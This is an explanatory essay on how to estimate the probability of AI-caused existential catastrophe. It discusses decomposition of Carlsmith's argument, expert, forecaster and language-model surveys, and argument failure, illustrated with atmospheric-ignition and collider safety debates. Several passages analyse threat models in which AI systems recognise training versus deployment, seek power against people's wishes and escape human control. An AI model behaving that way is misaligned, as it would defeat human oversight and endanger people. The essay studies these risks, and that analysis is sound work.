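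*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a longer list of claims. One claim, which Carlsmith does not treat as a separate step, is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The list also distinguishes between having goals that conflict with human ones and seeking power to achieve them.

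Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to the single claim that AI systems will seek power against people's wishes. This person later decides that the systems must first acquire goals that conflict with people's (70%), then understand their own situation (80%, given the first), and then seek power (60%, given both). The product is 34%, so the estimate falls by almost half.

The estimate may have fallen because the person overlooked real obstacles when giving the original 60%, or because they were too reluctant to give the new steps high probabilities, as Yudkowsky would suspect. Which explanation is right depends on whether each new step is still in serious doubt once the earlier ones have happened. A system that has acquired conflicting goals and is capable enough to be dangerous may be almost certain to understand its own situation, in which case the 80% should be closer to 100%.

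Carlsmith makes a similar point in his reply to Soares. Some predictions need many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, and splitting them into steps shows how unlikely they are. Other predictions look like long chains only because someone has split one uncertainty into pieces. Carlsmith thinks telling the two apart takes judgement, and that a common cause linking several steps should become its own step.

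Listing many routes to catastrophe can inflate the overall probability, just as listing many steps can shrink it. If ten independent routes each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 26%. If a worried forecaster rounds each one up to 10%, which still sounds modest, the overall chance becomes 65%.

### Replacing each number with a range

A single probability for each step doesn't show how unsure people are about it. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates's essay for a contest on the future of AI, instead uses the full spread of answers from a survey of 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk. Respondents assumed that someone would invent artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, and estimated the probability of each of six steps from there to a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%.

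Bates then borrowed a method from other researchers' work on the chance of life elsewhere in the universe. A computer generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, taking the answer to each step from a randomly chosen respondent. The risk was below 3% in about half of these forecasts and at least 50% in about one in twenty. The mean was about 9.6%.

Low answers have this effect because later steps cannot raise the product. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% would not change that.

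A two-step example shows how the mean and the median come apart. Suppose each step has either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, the forecaster considers both values equally likely, and the steps are unrelated. There are then four equally likely worlds, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median risk is 9%, and the mean is 25%. A forecaster who had simply used 50% for each step would also have got 25%. When the steps are unrelated, using ranges leaves the mean unchanged but shows that most worlds are safer than the mean suggests. (Bates's 18.7% was higher than 9.6% because it used a different kind of average for each step, one that gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%.)

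Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution costing 20 would certainly prevent it. Someone who does not know which of the four worlds is real faces a 25% chance of catastrophe, or an expected loss of 25, so the precaution is worth buying. Using the median would give an expected loss of 9, and the person would wrongly reject the precaution. The mean is therefore the right figure for a decision based on expected value.

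The full range is useful for a different decision, whether to investigate first. If research could reveal in time which world is real, people would buy the precaution only in the world with an 81% risk. Their average cost would be (1 + 9 + 9 + 20) ÷ 4 = 9.75, instead of 20, so the research would be worth up to 10.25 units. Bates draws a similar conclusion about AI, and wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether the real risk is high or low, since a policy designed for the average might suit neither case.

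The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, a geometric mean, which very small values pull down sharply. Critics objected that anyone who believed the simulated worlds were equally likely should bet at the arithmetic mean, 9.6%. Bates answered that the geometric mean was a reasonable way to combine different people's opinions, and that no single figure was as informative as the whole range. Part of this dispute is about what the survey answers represent. The arithmetic mean follows from the ordinary rules of probability if the answers are possible states of the world, but there are several defensible ways to combine them if they are rival guesses about one unknown number.

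The simulation also assumes that the answers to different steps are unrelated. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next, but random mixing gives most of the artificial forecasts both optimistic and pessimistic answers. In the two-step example, if both steps are at 10% or both are at 90%, the risk is either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead of mixing them, the mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%.

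### Signs that a breakdown has gone wrong

If a forecaster divides the same scenario differently and gets a different total, some of the probabilities may be wrong. Soares got 77% from three steps, then 69% from Carlsmith's six, and concluded that he had probably set some of his numbers too low. A forecaster can also check the product against a direct estimate of the outcome. In Bates's survey, the direct estimate was 23.2%, reasonably close to the 18.7% from multiplying. Someone who gets 20% one way and 2% the other should look for the step responsible before trusting either figure.

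Another bad sign is that all the probabilities are close to 50%, and the later ones are the same as if the earlier steps had never happened. The forecaster can check for this by describing the world just before the last step. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments may be frightened enough to act, or they may already have shown that they can't. A forecaster who considered neither possibility probably estimated the last step for today's world.

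To check for missing routes, the forecaster can remove one step at a time and ask whether the outcome could still happen. If it could, the forecaster should add the probability of that route to the total. For example, a company might build a dangerous system without the strong incentive in Carlsmith's second step. The added probability may be small, but the forecaster should not assume it is zero.

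Finally, the forecaster can break down the opposite outcome. Soares gave an example, using numbers that were not his own, in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), making AI safe is fairly easy (75%), and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently (60%). Multiplying these gives survival a 22.5% chance. The chances of survival and catastrophe must add up to 100%, so this argument cannot be right if the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three conditions, since even a less competent group of researchers could solve an easy problem.

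## Asking experts and forecasters for a probability

Someone who does not trust their own breakdown can ask people who know more about AI or who have a good forecasting record. Survey teams have asked skilled forecasters, full-time AI safety workers, thousands of AI researchers and, in November 2026, AI systems. The median answers range from under 0.5% to 25%. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions and respondents.

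### Who answered and what they said

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). A randomly chosen 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates from the same answers that the mean was 16.2% and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The researchers disagreed widely, and a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to more than three times the median.

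Experts on AI may not be good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also recruited *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They made up about half of the 169 participants, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

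*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Some former participants blamed the format in comments on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a team of mostly anonymous usernames. The failure to agree may therefore be weak evidence about whether better conversations would help. The institute later organised a more structured debate between sceptics and worried experts.

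People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people in that field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. These estimates include causes other than AI.

Since 2025 two other groups have estimated the risk of lesser catastrophes. The first was a group of 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study run by researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds, reading each other's reasons and revising their answers in between. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes this method as suited to fields with little hard data. The experts gave 18 of the 24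 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them (University of Queensland, 2026).

The second group is a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which over 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow AI progress by 2030, where AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

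| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 4.75% |
| Existential risk leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
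| AI expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people die because of AI | 2100 | 2% |
| AI expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die because of AI | 2100 | 10% |

Individual researchers have given still higher figures. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a deadline. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covered a third estimate in September 2026. These three people chose to speak publicly, so their figures are weak evidence of what a typical researcher believes.

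### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

In the Delphi study, an event was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars to about six Hurricane Katrinas, so by his measure $100 billion is less than the damage from one. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the study found a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. This description doesn't make clear that an event could qualify as catastrophic without killing anyone.

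In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the probabilities depended heavily on how much harm the question specified. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe killing over 10% of people by the same year, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The median superforecaster gave the smaller event an even higher probability, 70%, so superforecasters can consider extinction from AI unlikely and still expect AI to cause serious harm.

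Leaving out the condition can change the probability as much as redefining the outcome can. A forecaster who accepted the panel's estimates of 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, and thought the two equally likely, would have an overall estimate of 6%.

A deadline should also affect the answer, since extinction within 100 years cannot be more likely than extinction at any time. Grace and colleagues tested this by asking 655 other researchers the same question with a limit of 100 years. The median was again 5%, but 41% of these researchers answered 10% or more, compared with 47% when there was no limit. Perhaps most of the researchers thought that the danger, if real, would come within a century, or perhaps 5% was the number that came to mind for something unlikely but serious.

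A third group of 661 researchers gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. This is only one way AI could cause it, so the answer should have been no higher than the one for AI in general. The median was 10%, twice as high, and the 2022 survey had produced the same pattern. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe, as mentioning a Soviet invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

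The researchers also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst category was 9%, far below the 16.2% for the direct question. This is surprising because respondents had to assume that such machines would exist and could count bad outcomes besides extinction. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the highest answers. The median was 5% for both questions, which is a reason to trust it more than the mean.

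The same researchers' forecasts of when AI will arrive were far less stable. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116, though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Any probability of catastrophe by a certain date taken from this survey therefore depends on a timetable that can shift by 69 years with the wording of the question.

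### Who chooses to reply

About 15% of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. Grace responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Only about 10% of those who took part said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%.

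Few people dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace calculates that even if everyone who left early or skipped a question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. This is good evidence against the charge that committed activists produced the result. But the 85% of those contacted who didn't take part may differ from participants in ways nobody measured, so we don't know how they would have answered.

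A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not their main concern. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%. The result is compatible with Grace's survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something likelier. In Grace's survey, 86% of those asked thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

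Opinions about policy also don't reveal what probability someone assigns to a catastrophe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone might want this because they put the probability of extinction at 30%, because they put it at 1% and consider even that too high, or because they are worried about jobs.

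Selection probably had more influence on the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the tournament's announcement said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so some of the gap may reflect a general outlook on danger more than knowledge of AI.

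Selection bias is strongest among the leaders at the February 2026 summit, since few people who consider the risk negligible would build a career on reducing it. These leaders have also studied the arguments for longer than almost anyone else. Their 25% estimate may be high because they know more or because only worried people joined the field, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone. Dismissing the estimate as biased would repeat the mistake of treating a biased reaction as evidence of safety.

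### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 American college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, the organisers first showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

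Since 2% is 1 in 50, the second AI figure is 600,000 times smaller than the first. Taken literally, it makes human extinction from AI a hundred times less likely than one person's death by lightning. Few policies, if any, would make sense at both figures. Most of these people probably had no settled probability in mind and based their answers on whatever the question supplied.

The organisers changed both the format of the answer and the examples, so the lower figure doesn't by itself show that a scale from 0 to 100 inflates small risks. The lower figure could itself be too low, because a list of examples that runs down to 1 in 10 million could pull answers down. A commenter on the tournament's announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group everyday examples as odds.

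Experts may not be as easily swayed. Grace doubts that format explains the researchers' 5%, because someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to stand for tiny risks. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers than the rest. If reflection corrected an inflated first guess, their answers should have been lower. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not replace the experiment. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected the effect to be smaller for the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had views. A critic replied that a 600,000-fold effect could shrink a great deal and still matter.

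### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* gives the results. Both groups had greatly underestimated AI, and the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

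| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, so neither group was simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

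Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though it still did not beat extending the trend. This supports using a group's median over any one member's forecast, at least for short-term questions.

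The results do not show which group is right about 2100. Forecasters who did well on the 38 questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk than those who did badly. This is less surprising given that the participants most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed in their predictions for 45 shorter-term indicators. If both groups make the same predictions for 2025, checking those predictions cannot show which group is right about the end of the century.

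The underestimate of AI progress is a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38%, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving a 50% chance to very powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.76% chance to extinction if it arrives. Learning that such AI is certain to arrive would only double the estimate to 0.76%, still well below the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap comes from how dangerous such AI would be, which mathematics test scores don't directly measure. Faster progress could also increase the danger by leaving people less time to prepare, which is why the 2026 panel gave higher probabilities for a world with rapid progress.

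More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%. But even reaching 2100 safely would hardly settle which group was right about extinction. Someone who says 0.38% expects survival with a probability of 99.62%, and someone who says 3% expects it with a probability of 97%. Survival would favour the first forecaster by only

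0.9962 ÷ 0.97 = 1.027,

or odds of about 1.03 to 1. It would take about a hundred unrelated risks of this kind, none of which happened, to favour the lower forecaster by 14 to 1. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

### Two hundred and forty-one machines that agree

In November 2026 Kauk put the question from Grace's survey to 241 language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a range and a likely cause, and Kauk repeated every query five times. The median probability was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave probabilities between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much. Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

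Such close agreement would be impressive if each model had reached its answer separately. Suppose every estimate has a typical error of *s* percentage points, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The typical error of the average of *n* models is then

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

If 241 models each had a typical error of 10 points, their average would be off by about 0.6 points if the errors were unrelated. If the correlation between errors were 0.8, the average would be off by about 8.9 points, and adding thousands more models would barely help.

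The errors are probably closely related. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which includes news stories about expert surveys and may include Grace's question with its published results. They also train models to give answers that people find acceptable, and 10% may be a safe answer. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. He concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. A chatbot's estimate may therefore reflect the views of the same researchers as a survey, even when the two figures differ.

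Some of the variation is harder to explain as repetition of published figures. The more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. This may be because more capable models have some information about their own abilities, or because they have absorbed more writing by people worried about AI. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher, and letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best estimate. Kauk suggests testing whether models give similar estimates when developers keep published figures out of the training data. Until someone does that, the 10% estimate is mainly evidence of what people have written about AI risk.

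### Whether policy should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, a probability deserves trust if it rests on a count of how often the harm occurred in similar past cases (a *reference class*), on a well-tested theory, or on the record of a forecaster who has been right about such questions before. Insurers can count past car crashes, and NASA can use physics to calculate the chance that the asteroid Bennu will hit Earth. Extinction by AI, they argue, has no reference class, and no theory of AI yields a probability for it. Forecasters also lack a relevant track record, because skill on ordinary questions doesn't establish skill on very rare events.

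They also think that a government owes its citizens a justification for costly restrictions, and that a number with no method behind it cannot provide one. The survey evidence mostly supports their doubts about reliability. Estimates change with the wording, skilled groups disagree by a factor of eight, and the tournament's first results don't show which group forecasts better. IDM notes that many risk-management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", which would normally trigger compulsory action. A fixed threshold like this would be easy to cross or evade, because a change in wording alone moved the researchers' median from 5% to 10%.

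Grace replies that nobody can avoid guessing. When a government decides whether to rush or regulate a technology, it is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if no official writes down a probability. The guesses of many informed people may be better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that some policies work well across a wide range of probabilities, so officials need not choose one, but this helps only where such policies exist.

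Governments also make serious decisions without any of the three foundations. President Kennedy had none of them for nuclear war, yet he had to judge how far to push the Soviet Union. A strict ban on unsupported probabilities would have prevented him from estimating how likely war was. It would also rule out low estimates of AI risk as well as high ones, so an official who rejects the safety leaders' 25% as a guess cannot then rely on the superforecasters' 0.38%, or on LeCun's near-zero, to show that the danger is small.

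Grace also argues that the survey is useful even if every number in it is wrong. People used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. The survey shows that this was false. It is evidence that the field does not confidently believe its technology to be safe, and Grace sees this as a reason to investigate further rather than to act on the exact figures.

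How reliable a probability needs to be depends on the decision it is used for. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of AI companies racing each other. Its main version uses a 75% chance of catastrophe if the companies develop AI at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that version, a common rule on speed lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with racing. An alternative version uses 25%, the probability that another group, Samotsvety Forecasting, gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. There, the rule lowers the chance by 21 points. If the rest of the model is right, the rule makes people safer in both versions, and a government could accept that conclusion without deciding which group to believe. But it could not use the model to decide how much economic growth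 to give up for the rule, because the answer depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to check.

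## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers should not simply adopt that figure, because it holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that matters to anyone facing the risk is then

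P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Its readers must estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case. Suppose both of these probabilities are one in a thousand. The total is

10<sup>-9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>-6</sup>,

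or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all the remaining risk comes from *argument failure*, the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible makes only the first half of the formula zero.

The chance that an argument is wrong matters most when the risk it estimates is tiny. Adding one in a million to a risk of 10% hardly changes it, and few people would care about an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire.

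### How often good arguments fail

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. A model error occurs when scientists have the right theory but leave out something important in applying it. A calculation error led NASA to lose a spacecraft at Mars in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

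Retracted papers give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Flawed papers may be less common in physics than in medicine, but many are never retracted. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is therefore probably not too pessimistic for a long argument, though a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

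Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning still permits acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can rule out every possible error in an argument that doing so is safe. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so as dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Someone who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong, and that reports deserve to be taken at face value, should still raise an estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

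### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to fuse others until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took this seriously enough to travel by train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men decided that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite.

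Hans Bethe made a first calculation and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. Hours before the first test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves was not pleased at first, but *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) quotes him as later saying that the talk had calmed people's nerves.

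Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report in 1946, the year after the test. A nuclear fire can spread only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons. The electrons give off X-rays, which carry the energy away because air is transparent to them. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they based the chance of fusion on the full size of the nuclei, and assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic likely reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose.

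According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), the report also mentioned a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure the missing fusion rates and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. This strengthened the argument, but the measurements came years after the first explosion.

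The best-known number in this story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, not from the report. In 1959 she described a conversation in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck added that "calculation proved the figures slightly less". Yiu (2020) reprints the passage in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. When a radiation physicist revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

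Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts this, because Compton apparently never corrected a story that made him look reckless. But Kent finds nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could have calculated such a figure. In 2000 Bethe suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations, so he may still have been worried.

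Three in a million could be a sensible estimate of the chance of ignition, even though the physicists' argument implied no risk, because they could have overlooked something. If the chance of a flaw in the argument was 1 in 1,000, and the chance of ignition given a flaw was 3 in 1,000, the overall chance would be three in a million. There is no evidence that Compton reasoned this way.

Horgan and a 2025 Guardian article, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it escaping human control*, both misstate the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the original. The article covers a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and three students that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. But the atmospheric calculation rested on well-tested physics. AI has no such theory, so the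 chance that the argument is wrong would be a much larger part of any estimate.

Nuclear physicists were right about the atmosphere, but they later made a serious error in predicting the size of an explosion. In 1954, Los Alamos designers expected a test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million. Their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers made this error even though they understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high.

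### Two colliders and a series of safety arguments

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea but said the collider might produce *strangelets*, small clumps of a hypothetical form of matter. A dangerous strangelet could convert the whole Earth into the same form of matter.

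*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a commentary by the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who listed the conditions on which the strangelet risk from RHIC depended. Strangelets would have to exist, form fairly stable lumps, carry a negative charge (although theory strongly favoured a positive one), and be small enough for RHIC to create. Glashow and Wilson considered most of these conditions unlikely.

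A committee appointed by the laboratory concluded in its *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. It also offered evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used a similar argument about stars to conclude that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". If collisions in space produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside stars and make them explode, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do.

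Kent showed that these observations were less reassuring than both groups had suggested. The CERN group's main limit on the risk was 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. With six billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean an expected loss of 120 lives. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent agreed that the true risk might well be zero, but he argued that a limit can reassure people by itself only if they would accept a risk that high.

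Both groups had also misinterpreted their own figures. The CERN physicists wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk were as high as their limit allowed, those runs would cause one catastrophe on average, and the Earth would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed. The Brookhaven committee described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Such limits came from assuming that cosmic rays would have created one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, on average, over its lifetime. The Moon would still have had a 37% chance of escaping under that assumption, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size.

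After Kent's criticism, the committee withdrew its reassuring remarks and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent knew of no attempt to have the government reconsider its approval, which had been based partly on the committee's original report. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a delay at Brookhaven could have benefited CERN, so Brookhaven had a reason to want a quick answer. Kent's own paper also mistakenly doubled one of the committee's limits. The error did not affect his argument, and he corrected it only in 2015, after a reader queried it.

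Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the CERN group's argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was supposed to rule out. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival alone could not show that collisions were safe, because only people on surviving planets can ask the question. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets form, and estimated the risk to be below one in a trillion per year.

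The fear of black holes returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine that CERN started in 2008. Under some theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to vanish almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody had ever observed such radiation. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore asked what would happen if that expectation was wrong.

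Cosmic rays alone did not show that colliders were safe, because a black hole created by a cosmic ray would move so fast that, if it had no electric charge, it could pass straight through the Earth. One made in a collider might be slow enough to stay and grow. Giddings and Mangano replied that most such black holes would start with a charge, which would make the fast ones stop inside the Earth or the Sun. The process that would remove the charge relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, so a black hole that was stable and uncharged would be very odd.

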